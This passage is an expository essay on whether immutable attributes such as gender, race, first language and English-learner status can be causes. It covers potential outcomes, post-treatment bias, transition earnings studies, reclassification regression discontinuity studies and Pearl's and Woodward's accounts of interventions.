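This can fail, even though it looks obvious, because it treats Y_t(u) as a single number and so assumes that how u came to have t makes no difference. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some add formula. If a program persuaded more mothers to start, their babies might not gain the same weight as babies whose mothers chose to start without it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that versions of a treatment may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect.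 Smoking probably meets this condition for lung cancer. Researchers have argued at length over whether obesity meets it, since people can lose weight in many ways.

Gender often fails the requirement that a treatment have only one version. Suppose Eva applies for a job and is offered 40,000 dollars. She would have been offered 42,000 had her application form said "male", 45,000 had her parents and teachers brought her up as a boy, and 47,000 had she been male from conception. Her outcome "as a male" therefore has no single value, and the effect of gender on her offer is 2,000, 5,000 or 7,000 dollars, depending on the version.

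Comparing Eva with the men in the data does not resolve this. Suppose Adam was offered 47,000 dollars. His form says "male", but he also grew up as a boy and has been male since conception, so his offer reflects all three versions. Someone who subtracts Eva's offer from Adam's and calls the difference "the effect of the form" is probably attributing the effects of their different upbringings to the form.

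Race can also be ambiguous because its categories are broad. *Causal agnosticism about race* points out that "Black" in American income data covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, who may arrive with advanced degrees because immigration policy selects for them, and the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families had far less chance to build wealth. The question "What would he have earned had he been Black?" could have quite different answers depending on which group is meant.

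The remedy is to name the intervention. Daniel and colleagues say that it can be infeasible, but it has to be specific enough, and applying it to everyone should not change the outcomes of people who already have the attribute. Writing "male" on every application form passes this test, because it leaves the men's forms as they were. So does bringing up every child as a boy, at least for the men who grew up that way. Each of these interventions gives Eva a definite potential outcome. They add that consistency can also hold in a weaker form, on average among people with the same background, when no single intervention would satisfy it for each individual.

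Weinberger objects that Marcellesi's embryo experiment, even if it makes sense, has little to do with most claims of discrimination. Someone who was turned down for a job last week is not usually asking what would have happened had she lived her whole life as a person of another race. In that life she would have had a different education and different friends, and she probably wouldn't have applied for that job.

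### Timing

If a person's sex dates from conception, her schooling, skills and income all come after it. Adjusting for such later variables as though they were confounders causes *post-treatment bias*. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) notes that adjusting for almost any variable in a study of gender risks this bias, because nearly everything measurable about a person comes after conception.

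Suppose a firm pays trained workers 50,000 dollars and untrained workers 30,000, regardless of sex, but trains 70 percent of its men and only 30 percent of its women because its managers prefer to train men. The men earn 44,000 dollars on average and the women 36,000. The whole gap of 8,000 dollars is due to how the firm treats women. But a researcher who compares trained women with trained men, and untrained women with untrained men, will find no difference in pay, because training is a mediator and adjusting for it removes the entire effect.

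Choosing whom to study can have a similar result. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) gives the example of studies that include only people the police have arrested, when the arrests may result from discrimination. In a hypothetical case, police arrest 100 White people, all on strong evidence, and 200 Black people, half on strong evidence and half on weak. The prosecutor charges everyone arrested on strong evidence. He also charges half of the Black people arrested on weak evidence, although he would have released White people in the same position. He therefore charges all of the White arrestees but only 75 percent of the Black ones, which makes him look more lenient toward Black arrestees even though he treats them worse than he would treat White arrestees with the same evidence against them.

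A record of how strong the evidence was would not solve the problem. The researcher would find equal treatment in the strong cases and, in the weak ones, no White arrestees to compare with the Black arrestees. This is a failure of *positivity*, the requirement that people with any given background X = x have some chance of being in each group:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

*Causal agnosticism about race* argues that segregation and discrimination often produce such failures. In the South before the Civil War, for example, no enslaved person held a privileged position, so there was nobody to compare with the White people who did. Even where exceptions exist, such as rich Black neighborhoods and poor White ones, a particular city may have too few of them to support an estimate.

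One reply is that income and neighborhood come after race, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race should not adjust for them, which would make the missing combinations irrelevant. *Causal agnosticism about race* answers that poverty and segregation also help create and maintain racial categories, so the causal arrows run both ways. But the arrows need not form a loop if we date each cause and effect. A grandmother's poverty may have influenced how her society later classified her family, and that classification may now influence what her grandson earns.

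Sex is fixed early, which in one respect makes its effects easier to study. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) relays the suggestion that biological sex is in effect randomized at birth. If so, it has no confounders, and the unadjusted gap between men and women estimates the total effect of sex. Suk and Lyu likewise assume no confounders for gender, but allow for them for English-learner status.

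This total effect includes everything that has happened to people because of their sex, from the toys their parents bought them to the jobs they chose, so we cannot use it to judge whether a particular employer was unfair. The comparison must also cover everyone, or a random sample. A firm's payroll lists only the people it hired, so it has the same problem as the arrest records.

Children inherit race from parents who may also pass on wealth or debt. The parents' wealth predates the child, so it looks like a confounder for the effect of the child's race, but the parents may be poor because employers discriminated against them. Whether a study adjusts for their wealth determines whether its estimate includes that history, and both estimates could be worth knowing.

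Whether a variable comes too late to adjust for therefore depends on the treatment. If the treatment is being male from conception, a researcher should not adjust for Eva's qualifications. If it is the word "male" on her form, she already had her qualifications when the employer read it, so a fair comparison with Adam has to adjust for them. Greiner and Rubin (2011) use this distinction in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, where they propose studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. A perception begins at a particular moment, and a researcher can safely adjust for everything before it.

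### How much the arguments prove

Hainmueller's *Causation and Manipulation II* quotes the economist James Heckman, who accuses Holland of conflating the definition of a causal effect, which Heckman calls "a purely mental act", with the difficulty of estimating the effect from data. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that gender has no effect on earnings merely because nobody can randomize gender. Post-treatment bias and failures of positivity are also difficulties of estimation. They can make it impossible to recover the effect of race or gender from the available data, but they give us no reason to doubt that there is one.

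Ambiguity is a different problem, because the mental act is missing. Someone who asks what Eva would have earned "as a male" has not yet chosen whether to change the form, the upbringing or the chromosomes. We can repair the question by choosing. We can usually repair problems of independence the same way, by saying whether the place of arrest stays fixed or varies with race. The question is hard to repair only in cases like the reversed debate, where we might never finish listing what to change.

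Of the four arguments, only the one from identity could show that there is no effect to find. It does so for race only if we define race by actual ancestry and accept that nobody could have had different ancestors. The further claim that race is not a cause also requires premise 5, which Marcellesi gives good reasons to doubt. Even if we grant all of this, the effect would be undefined, not zero, so an employer could not use the argument to show that race made no difference to whom he hired.

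## How fixed gender, race, first language and English-learner status are

Suk and Lyu list gender, race and English-learner status together as non-manipulable characteristics, yet a school can end a student's English-learner status at the close of a school year. Attributes that people call immutable differ a good deal in how fixed they are, and most have several parts, some much easier to change than others.

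### The parts of gender

"Gender" can refer to a person's chromosomes, hormones, appearance, legal sex or upbringing. Nobody can change an adult's chromosomes or upbringing, but medication can change hormone levels, surgery can change parts of the body, and a person can change legal sex by meeting the requirements a government sets.

Sweden has revised its rules for changing legal sex several times (von Essen, Moberg and Tilley 2026, *Transpersoner i Sverige*). In 1972 it became the first country with a systematic procedure for doing so. Applicants needed a diagnosis of gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between body and gender identity), two years of medical treatment and at least a year of living openly in the new gender, and they had to be sterilized. After Sweden dropped the sterilization rule in 2013, the number of people changing legal sex rose from about 50 a year to just under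 200. Since July 2025 applicants have needed only a certificate from a doctor or psychologist. Someone who was legally male in 2024 could therefore be legally female in 2026 without any change to their body.

The parts of gender can also change at different times in one person's life, or not at all. Among Swedes who received a diagnosis between 2006 and 2015, nearly 80 percent had started hormones within five years, but only about half had had surgery, and about half had changed their legal sex. Researchers studying people who "changed gender" have to specify which of these changes they mean.

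### Earnings before and after a gender transition

Several economists have used gender transitions to compare what the same worker earns as a man and as a woman. Schilt and Wiswall (2008), in *Before and After*, start from an imaginary experiment in which randomly chosen adults change gender overnight but keep the same skills and education. If the pay gap between men and women came entirely from differences in skills and education, nobody's earnings would change. If employers discriminate against women, the new women would earn less and the new men would earn more.

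Gender transition approximates a manipulation of gender. Schilt and Wiswall surveyed transgender people, mostly at three conferences in 2004 and 2005, and compared their hourly earnings in the last job before transition with those in the first job afterwards. Earnings fell by 31 log points, or about 27 percent, for the 16 people who had gone from male to female. They rose by about 10 log points, which is close to 10 percent, for the 27 who had gone from female to male. Adjusting for changes in education and type of job reduced this gain to 1.5 log points but hardly changed the loss for male-to-female workers.

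The sample was very small (43 people), and the conference attendees in it were about twice as likely as other workers to have a college degree. The study also left out anyone who had no job after transition, so it may have missed the largest losses.

In *Transgender Earnings Gaps in the United States*, Carpenter, Goodman and Lee (2024) used tax and Social Security records to find over 55,000 Americans who had changed both their recorded gender and their first name. Their before-and-after comparison covers those who changed their name by 2018, at age 28 or older. They measured how trans women's and trans men's earnings changed from four years before the name change to four years after, relative to cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth) of similar age and the same sex at birth. Trans women's earnings fell by 17.9 log points, or about 16 percent, relative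 to cisgender men's. Trans men's fell by 3.7 log points relative to cisgender women's. These figures include people with no earnings, and about half of trans women's loss came from a drop in the share who earned anything.

It may seem odd that trans men lost money too, if employers favor men. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a transition changes two things at once, because employers may now treat the worker as the other gender and also as transgender. Write m for the premium for being a man and p for the effect of being transgender. Trans women lose m, and trans men gain it:

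p − m = −17.9

p + m = −3.7

The solution is p = −10.8 and m = 7.1, so being transgender lowers earnings by 10.8 log points and being a man raises them by 7.1. But this assumes that p and m are the same for trans women and trans men. Suppose instead that employers pay people as women if they were born female or have become women. Trans men then gain no male premium, and trans women lose all of it. If the penalty for being transgender is still equal for both, the same data give a penalty of 3.7 and a male premium of 14.2, twice the first estimate. We can't determine from the earnings records which answer is right. Schilt and Wiswall's estimate of the gain from being a man has the same weakness, because they also assume one transition penalty for everyone.

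It is also hard to say when the period before transition ends. In *Dynamics in Employment and Earnings Before and After Transgender Transitioning*, de Weerd, Cawley and van Kippersluis (2026) identified 9,399 people in the Netherlands who had changed legal sex, started hormones or had surgery between 2014 and 2022. Earnings fell notably around the legal change for people going from male to female, while effects in the other direction were smaller and less certain. But many of the changes had begun years before the legal date.

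Earnings before a transition may also be unusually low. In a Swedish study that von Essen coauthored, trans people's position in the labor market gradually improves as they go through treatment, but much less than that of cisgender people of the same age. Von Essen and colleagues suggest that some trans people put off work until they can live in their own gender. If so, a trans woman's earnings before her transition are a poor guide to what a cisgender man with her skills would have earned.

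People also don't transition at random. Schilt and Wiswall acknowledge that those who expect to lose the most from transitioning may wait, or never transition at work. In their sample, male-to-female workers transitioned at about 40 on average, nearly ten years later than female-to-male workers, which is consistent with such delay.

Even a perfect study of this kind would estimate only the effect of transition. A woman who transitioned at 40 had a boy's upbringing and perhaps twenty years of a man's career, and she keeps whatever she gained from them. Schilt and Wiswall see this as an advantage, because it separates how employers treat a worker from what the worker learned as a child. But it also means we cannot learn from these studies what Eva, the job applicant with three different potential offers "as a male", would have earned if her parents had raised her as a boy, or if she had been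 male from conception.

### Race and its classification

If descent defines race, a person's race is fixed, since nobody can acquire new ancestors. Official classification is much less stable. Until 1910, Virginia law counted people as "colored" if at least a quarter of their ancestry was Black. That year the state lowered the threshold to one-sixteenth. A man with one Black great-grandparent went from legally White to legally colored, although his ancestry, looks and upbringing had not changed. The US census treated "Mexican" as a race in 1930, then went back to counting most Mexican Americans as White in 1940.

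Classification also depends on the country. Many people whom Americans would call Black would describe themselves in a Brazilian census as *pardo*, or brown.

The Virginia law comes fairly close to assigning a race, in the legal sense. A historian could in principle estimate the effect of the legal category by comparing people with one-eighth Black ancestry before and after 1910, provided that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. The estimate might be small if neighbors had decided what race these people were long before the law changed. Moving to Brazil would be a much worse test, because the person's language, job and surroundings would all change along with the category.

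### Four meanings of language status

The table of scores "as a native speaker" in the tutoring example did not specify what would have to change for Ana. Her first language, her proficiency in English, the language of the test, and her status as an English learner are easy to confuse with one another.

Ana's first language was settled in early childhood, and no school can go back and change it.

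Ana's English proficiency can change, because she can be taught. Researchers could assign places on an English course by lottery and compare the students who got a place with those who didn't. The study might take years, since Xu, Flanagan and Quintero (2025), in *Bulwark or Barrier?*, cite research that it typically takes up to seven years to become proficient in a new language. Suk and Lyu propose assigning something narrower, such as a short lesson on a question's vocabulary or a mathematics teacher who speaks the student's first language. The teacher would probably affect how much algebra Ana learns, whereas the vocabulary lesson would affect whether she understands the question.

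The language of the test is the easiest of the four to assign. Liu, Zumbo and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Causal DIF via Propensity Score Methods*, studied English and French versions of questions from an international mathematics test. If students with equal total scores find a question harder in French, the translator may have made it harder. The students who took the French version may also differ in motivation or in their parents' education, so Liu and colleagues matched students on a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a student with a given background belongs to one of the two groups. This matching balances the background variables in the data but may leave others unbalanced.

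A researcher could randomly assign bilingual students to one language version of a test or another. Any difference in results beyond chance would then be an effect of the version. That effect might not be the same for everyone, since a bilingual student may work out the meaning of a clumsy translation that would confuse someone who reads only French.

English-learner status is an administrative category. California typically identifies 160,000 new students a year as needing English support and reviews them annually (Hill, Novicoff and Deng, 2026, *Accelerating English Learner Progress by Improving Reclassification*). Taking a student out of the category is officially called *reclassification*. Each state sets its own criteria for this, which often rely mainly on tests of English (Najarro, 2026, *How State Reclassification Rules Impact Long-Term English Learners*).

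In *Academic Gatekeeping of English Learner-Classified Students*, Umansky and Khurana (2026) count 24 states that use only an overall score on an English test to decide English-learner status. California also requires a teacher's evaluation, consultation with the parents, and a standard of "basic skills" that each district sets. Two students in California with the same level of English and the same marks could have different statuses because they live in different districts.

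### Students on either side of a cut-off

Students who leave English-learner status usually do better than those who stay, but this gap is a poor measure of the status's effect, because schools release the students whose English is best. A *regression discontinuity* study avoids this problem by comparing students just above and just below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 30, a student who scores 30 and a student who scores 29 differ by one answer, which could be a lucky guess, so it is close to chance which of them becomes eligible to leave.

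The researcher fits one line to the later results of students below the pass mark and another to those of students above it, then measures the jump between the lines at the pass mark. The lines are needed because students with higher scores tend to do better later, even within a few points of the pass mark.

Xu and colleagues used this method in Texas, where eighth graders had to meet standards in spoken and written English, pass the state reading test and satisfy a teacher. They studied students from the 2012–13 to 2016–17 school years who had already met the language standards and were taking the reading test for the second time, usually because they had failed it the first time. This gave 21,044 observations, and the main estimates use only scores within five points of the pass mark.

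A committee made the final decision, so some students passed and stayed, while others failed and left anyway. Passing raised the probability of leaving English-learner status by about 39 percentage points. To allow for this, the researcher divides one jump by the other:

effect of leaving = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the probability of leaving

Suppose students who just passed were 3.9 percentage points less likely to graduate than students who just failed (an invented figure). The estimated effect of leaving English-learner status would be −3.9 ÷ 0.39 = −10 percentage points for the students whose status depended on their score.

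In the real data, leaving English-learner status made students more likely to earn credit in advanced high school courses but less likely to graduate. Both results make sense if the status gives students useful support and also keeps some of them out of demanding classes.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score for leaving English-learner status was also the pass mark for the reading test, and that students who kept failing might get extra reading lessons. Some of the difference in graduation could therefore come from those lessons. Some students in the comparison group also left English-learner status later, so the study compares entering high school without the status and entering high school with it.

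Umansky and Khurana did a similar study in 76 California districts, using 14,455 yearly observations of students who had passed the English test and were close to their district's cut-off for basic skills. On average, keeping these students in English-learner status had no statistically significant effect on their test scores, attendance or suspensions the following year. But in districts with stricter academic standards, the students who stayed did better in English language arts than those who left. This is the opposite of what we would expect if strict districts held students back for too long. Umansky and Khurana suggest that leaving may be a shock at first, or that ordinary classes may do too little for students who have just joined them.

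A statistically insignificant result can still be compatible with a real effect. Johnson (2020), in *The impact of English Learner reclassification on high school reading*, found no significant effect on English scores in a large California district, but could rule out only losses of more than 0.17 standard deviations and gains of more than 0.09. Ma and Winters (2025), in *Reclassifying English Learners*, argue that earlier regression discontinuity estimates were too imprecise to detect effects that would matter for policy. They instead compared Indiana students with their own earlier results and found a substantial, lasting drop after reclassification. This method could overstate the drop, because schools reclassify students after a good score, and some of those students' scores would have fallen anyway.

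The effect of leaving English-learner status also depends on where the cut-off for leaving is set. *The Effects of Changing Test-Based Policies for Reclassifying English Learners* (Robinson-Cimpian and Thompson, 2016) compares students in Los Angeles before and after California made its reclassification criteria harder to meet in 2006–07. Under the easier criteria, reclassification harmed high school students. The stricter criteria shifted the effect of reclassification by 0.18 standard deviations for English scores and by 11 percentage points for graduation. The effect of English-learner status therefore has no single value, even though the status is easy to assign.

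Students just above and just below a cut-off know about the same amount of English, so these studies estimate the effect of the category and the services that come with it. They provide little evidence about newcomers who score far below the cut-off, and none about the effect of growing up speaking English. Leaving the status is also different from never having had it, a limit that gender transition studies share. In the Texas sample, 95 percent of the students had been in US schools for at least five years, so the status could already have helped or harmed them by eighth grade.

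### Which attributes have confounders

Gender is harder to assign than English-learner status, but its effects are in one way easier to study. Because a child's sex is more or less random at conception, sex at birth has hardly any confounders. Rich and poor families have sons and daughters in about the same proportions, and so do immigrant families and families that have lived in the country for generations.

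English-learner status does have confounders. A family's immigration history affects which language the children hear at home, and so whether a school classifies them as English learners. It can also affect their mathematics in other ways, for instance if they missed a year of school during the move.

Suppose that 100 recent immigrants average 50 points on a test and 100 other students average 70, and that English-learner status makes no difference to anyone's score. If 90 of the recent immigrants and 10 of the others are English learners, the English learners will average 52 and everyone else 68. The 16-point gap comes entirely from immigration history, and it disappears if we compare students with the same history. If girls make up half of the immigrants and half of the others, girls and boys will both average 60, so we don't need to adjust for immigration history when comparing them.

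This advantage applies to sex at birth but not to every part of gender. The trans men and trans women whom Carpenter and colleagues studied grew up in households with average incomes of about $116,000 and $136,000, compared with about $85,000 for cisgender people. Higher family income probably makes it easier to change one's legal records and also tends to raise later earnings, so it confounds estimates of how a change of legal gender affects earnings. Even sex at birth may depend on the family in places where some parents use sex-selective abortion.

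First language, like race, comes from the parents, so their wealth or their habit of reading may be a confounder.

| Attribute | What someone could assign | What the assignment would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Legal sex or hormones, in adulthood | The effect of that change on a person whose upbringing stays the same |
| Race | A category in official records | The effect of the category on a person whose ancestry and looks stay the same |
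| First language | Nothing, after early childhood | No result, because there is no such experiment |
| English proficiency | A place on an English course | The effect of the course, and of better English if the course works |
| Language of the test | Either version, for bilingual students | Whether one version is harder for bilingual students |
| English-learner status | Staying or leaving, near a cut-off | The effect of the category and its services on students with similar English |

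## The case for causes that nobody can manipulate

Experimenters cannot assign a child's sex at conception, but Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, does not see this as a reason to deny that sex is a cause. He describes manipulation as a convenient way to learn about causal relations, which exist whether or not anyone intervenes. His main example is obesity, because some epidemiologists had argued that a person's weight has no well-defined effect on anything.

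### Variables that respond to other variables

For Pearl, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, and sex is a cause of height because height responds to sex. His models contain an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of the variables that directly affect it. Here is an invented one for height in centimeters, in which "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and good nutrition in childhood adds up to 20:

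height = 150 + 13 × male + nutrition

Suppose nutrition added 15 centimeters to Eva's height, so she is 165 centimeters tall. To find her height under do(male = 1), we set male to 1 in the equation and get 178. If her parents would have fed a son better, we need a second equation in which nutrition depends on sex, and the result is higher than 178.

We did not have to say how Eva came to be male, because Pearl defines do(X = x) as the smallest change that would make X equal to x, by whatever means, with every process that responds to X working as before. Someone building a model has to decide only which variables respond to which, or in Pearl's phrase, "who listens to whom". The arrow from sex to height is then like any other, though Holland would have called it meaningless.

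But we have to decide what a variable stands for before we can ask what responds to it. Pearl says that hormone content also responds to sex. This is right if "sex" means chromosomes, but many people count hormones as part of sex, and a variable cannot respond to something it is part of.

### Does obesity shorten life?

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined. They objected that studies using body mass index (BMI) do not specify how anyone would change a person's BMI, and that different ways of reaching the same BMI may lead to different risks of death. They preferred to ask about things people can change, such as how much soda they drink. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) quotes Hernán's complaint that an estimate of an ill-defined effect helps neither scientists,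 who cannot relate it to a mechanism, nor policy makers, who cannot turn it into an effective intervention.

Suppose Frank is obese and has a 10 percent risk of dying in the next ten years. Losing 20 kilograms of fat would in itself lower this risk by 2 percentage points. If he loses the fat by eating less, and the diet has no other effect on him, his risk falls to 8 percent. If he loses it by exercising, he also strengthens his heart, and his risk falls to 7 percent. If he loses it by taking up smoking to suppress his appetite, his risk rises to 13 percent.

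Hernán and Taubman consider a question with three answers badly posed. Pearl would answer 8 percent, because do(not obese) removes the fat and leaves Frank's exercise and smoking unchanged. The other two figures include the effects of exercise and smoking, which Pearl considers legitimate to study but distinct from the effect of obesity.

His best analogy is a car tire. Nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing something else, because of the gas law:

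PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, R is a constant, so the pressure P can change only if the volume V, the amount of air n or the temperature T also changes. Drivers still talk sensibly about the effect of tire pressure on how bumpy the road feels. Pearl adds that doctors measure blood pressure and discuss its effects without saying how they would change it. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

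Pearl uses smoking to explain why it is worth knowing the effects of causes that nobody can manipulate. No law or school program available today can stop people from smoking, but researchers could vary cigarette advertising and use the results to estimate the effect of smoking itself on cancer. That effect is a stable biological fact, whereas people's response to advertising varies from one culture to another. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could predict that a cigarette tax would not reduce cancer either, unless the tax also changed something else, such as how much people drink.

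The tire is a good example because the ride depends on the air almost entirely through its pressure. At thirty pounds per square inch, the ride feels much the same whether the pressure came from a pump or a hot afternoon. But there is no single smallest change that gives Frank a BMI of 25. He could reach it by losing only fat, or by losing less fat and some muscle, and his risk of death might differ between the two even if neither method had side effects. Daniel and colleagues similarly point out that losing fat from the waist seems to affect the heart differently than losing it from the hips.

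Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse proxy and says that a long list of factors would ideally describe obesity. His reply works for that list, because the effect of losing a specified amount of fat from a specified place can be defined even if no treatment does exactly that. But Hernán and Taubman criticized studies that used BMI, and their criticism holds for BMI.

The two sides also disagree about consistency, the condition that the observed outcome of someone who received treatment t is their potential outcome under t. Pearl says that in his framework this is a theorem, not an assumption. Daniel and colleagues observe that models like Pearl's in effect assume consistency for every variable in the diagram, while other potential-outcome methods assume it only for the treatment. If a model contains an equation that gives Frank one risk of death for each BMI, consistency follows, but we still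 need a reason to believe the equation.

Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, complain that obesity researchers still regularly conflate different meanings of "causal factor".

### From tire pressure to gender

Pressure has its own definition, the rate at which a gas transfers momentum to a wall, so we know what it would mean for pressure alone to be different. This is also fairly clear for sex, though less so, when the outcome is height. At Eva's conception, her father could have passed on a Y chromosome instead of an X, with the rest of her genes the same. We could instead imagine adding only the gene that starts male development, and that boy might grow to a different height than the first if other genes on the X and Y chromosomes also affect height. But anyone who cares about this ambiguity can remove it by saying which change they mean.

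When the outcome is a job offer, it is much less clear what the smallest change would leave in place. Suppose we make Eva male on the morning of her interview and alter nothing else. The employer then meets a man called Eva who is wearing a skirt and went to a girls' school. We could also change the name, the clothes and the school, as with the male "Clinton", but the idea of "the smallest change" was supposed to determine where we stop.

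It helps to specify when the change happens. Parents usually choose a name once they know the baby's sex, so they would have given Eva a different name if she had been male from conception. A change on the morning of the interview would come too late to affect her name. Pearl can write separate do-expressions for changing the word on Eva's form, her upbringing and her sex at conception, with potential offers of $42,000, $45,000 and $47,000 respectively. But his definition doesn't determine which of these interventions gives the effect of gender. A researcher who reports the result of do(gender = male) still has to say what "gender" stands for, which is roughly what Imbens and Rubin ask for when they want researchers to name the intervention.

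The argument from smoking carries over better. If we knew that the word "female" on a form had no effect on job offers, we could tell a government that removing it from forms would not narrow the pay gap, whatever the gap's causes were.

### Interventions without human action

Woodward's theory, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains causation in terms of interventions but does not require that a human being could carry them out. Suppose a lottery decides whether Ana gets tutoring. The lottery is an intervention on tutoring, with respect to her test score, if it meets four conditions:

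- The lottery alone determines whether Ana gets tutoring.
- It does not affect her score by another route, for example by putting the winners in a good mood.
- Nothing that affects scores by another route also influences the lottery, as would happen if the teacher rigged the draw in favor of hard workers.
- It leaves the other causes of her score as they were, except for any that tutoring itself changes.

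None of these conditions requires human action. A storm that closed some tutoring centers but not others might meet them, and the chance process that determines a child's sex at conception comes close to meeting them.

In their *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and other critics, Vandenbroucke and his coauthors say that Pearl and Woodward both allow any logically possible change in a variable, and so would see no intrinsic difficulty in defining the effect of obesity or race. This describes Pearl better than Woodward, who distinguishes setting a variable to a new value in an equation from an intervention, which has to be possible in some meaningful sense.

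We can define a variable that is 1 for a kitten and 0 for a lizard, and write an equation in which warm-bloodedness depends on it. Being a kitten then causes warm-bloodedness if setting values in an equation is enough for causation, but not if the intervention has to be possible, because nobody has a coherent idea of what turning a lizard into a kitten would be. Woodward expects some readers to find it obvious that being a raven causes a bird to be black, and others to want to replace that claim with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that control a raven's pigment.

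Even on the stricter version, an intervention does not have to be physically possible. Woodward's test is whether we have well-grounded theories that reliably predict what would happen under the intervention, as Newton's theory does for the moon and the tides. Sex seems to pass this test for some outcomes and not for others. Biologists know enough about growth to estimate how tall Eva would have been as a man. We have no comparable theory for predicting what she would have earned after thirty years of different treatment by parents, teachers and employers.

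### Laws of nature

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has tried to define a hypothetical intervention without mentioning human action at all. For VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, a hypothetical intervention that sets X to x is simply the supposition that X = x. It is well defined for an outcome Y if, for every person i in the population, there is a single value Y_x(i) that meets this condition:

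X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail Y = Y_x(i)

A genetic variant can pass this test even if nobody can alter it, because we can fairly easily imagine that one variant being different and everything else being the same. Daniel and colleagues say this of BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. A woman who inherited such a mutation could have been born without it and with all her other genes the same.

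The temperature of a town is a harder case. For it to be 40 degrees and not 30, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighboring towns might also have to differ, and they could differ in many ways. Pearl replies that we should hold all these factors at their present values, change the temperature and watch what happens. His method gives a definite answer about whether the heat would melt an ice cream. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients to expect in a heat wave, since the number may depend on whether the hot air is humid and still. When the outcome is pay, gender is more like the temperature than the gene, because so much else usually varies with it.

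A treatment can be easy to manipulate and still not be well defined by VanderWeele's definition. Total cholesterol is an example. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes how philosophers and statisticians have required a variable to have well-defined interventions before it can be studied as a cause, though they disagree about which interventions qualify.

He also notes that a question can become less ambiguous if we measure the outcome more coarsely, for instance by asking only whether someone's blood pressure is above 130. This is useful for Eva, who was in fact offered 40,000 dollars. "How much more would she have been offered as a man?" has three answers, but all three potential offers are above 40,000, so the answer to "Would she have been offered more?" is yes in each case. We can therefore be confident that her gender lowered her offer, in every sense of "gender"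 we have considered, even though the size of the effect depends on which sense we use.

When a treatment has several versions, VanderWeele says that under further assumptions we can read the estimate as an average over the versions, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose that people who are thin because they eat little have an 8 percent risk of death, and people who are thin because they smoke have a 12 percent risk. In a country where 70 percent of thin people are in the first group and the rest are in the second, the average is 9.2 percent. In a country where the groups are equal in size, it is 10 percent. This average is a real quantity, but it lacks the stability across populations that Pearl values in the effect of smoking.

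The weak point of the definition is "the state of the universe". Eva is female in the actual universe, so if we suppose she is male, something else must have been different too, even if only which sperm reached the egg. The laws of nature don't determine which difference to choose. VanderWeele advises specifying the imagined state further until it fixes the outcome, and in hard cases the answer depends mostly on how we specify it.

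### Race and sex in health research

Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour's 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes* replies to VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who had proposed a way to interpret regression coefficients for race without imagining a change in anyone's race. The Glymours hold that race and sex can affect people whether or not either can be manipulated.

Glymour and Spiegelman (2017) give a practical argument for the same conclusion in *Evaluating public health interventions*. They count sex, race and biological characteristics such as obesity as important determinants of health, and say that estimating their overall effects is often a natural starting point for research on disparities. Researchers can then study the biological and social pathways behind an effect and use the findings to design interventions. Suppose a health department finds that men in its city die five years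 earlier than women. It cannot change anyone's sex, but it can find out how much of the difference comes from smoking, dangerous jobs and delayed doctor visits.

This works well for sex, which has hardly any confounders, so the five-year gap is close to a causal effect. For race, the overall estimate depends on decisions about family background that researchers must make before they start. The health department seems to need only the gap to begin its work, as a skeptic could also point out, but its next steps require knowing the causes, because it would waste money on a pathway that is only correlated with the gap.

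Daniel and colleagues call the controversy over whether race is a cause "a storm in a teacup" for epidemiology. They think epidemiologists seldom want to know what would have happened to a group of men had they been women, but often want to know whether something else affects men and women differently. For example, when Britain's chief medical officers revised their advice on drinking, a committee reviewed the effects of alcohol on men and women separately and concluded that the limits should be the same for both. To do this, the committee had to imagine people drinking less, but not changing sex.

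Some claims are harder to rephrase this way. According to intersectionality theory, belonging to two disadvantaged groups can have consequences that we would not predict by adding up the disadvantages of each. Social scientists have complained that they cannot get testable predictions from the theory. The philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson responded in 2016 by interpreting some of its characteristic claims as causal claims, which researchers can represent in causal diagrams and test against data.

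Suppose an employer interviews 60 percent of White men who apply, 50 percent of White women, 50 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Black women. With F = 1 for women and B = 1 for Black applicants, and 0 otherwise, the interview rate in percent is

60 − 10F − 10B − 30FB

If the two disadvantages added up, the employer would interview 40 percent of Black women. The last term is the extra 30 percentage points they lose. An analysis of only women, or only Black applicants, would miss it.

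The equation describes four averages, so it does not show that anyone's race or sex caused the differences between them. The applicants might, for example, have differed in experience. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson need causal assumptions to get from the averages to effects, and they also defend the idea that membership in a demographic category can have effects. A follower of Holland could accept the arithmetic but deny that F and B are causes, and would then have to find some treatment, such as a hiring rule, whose effect is worse for Black women than for anyone else. Such a treatment often exists, though we may not know what it is when we first notice the missing 30 points.

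### Suspending judgment

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks that we should neither affirm nor deny that race is a cause. He argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on a causal hypothesis with many unmeasured confounders, and that every hypothesis that race causes something has them. His conclusion is about what our evidence supports, so it is compatible with race having large effects.

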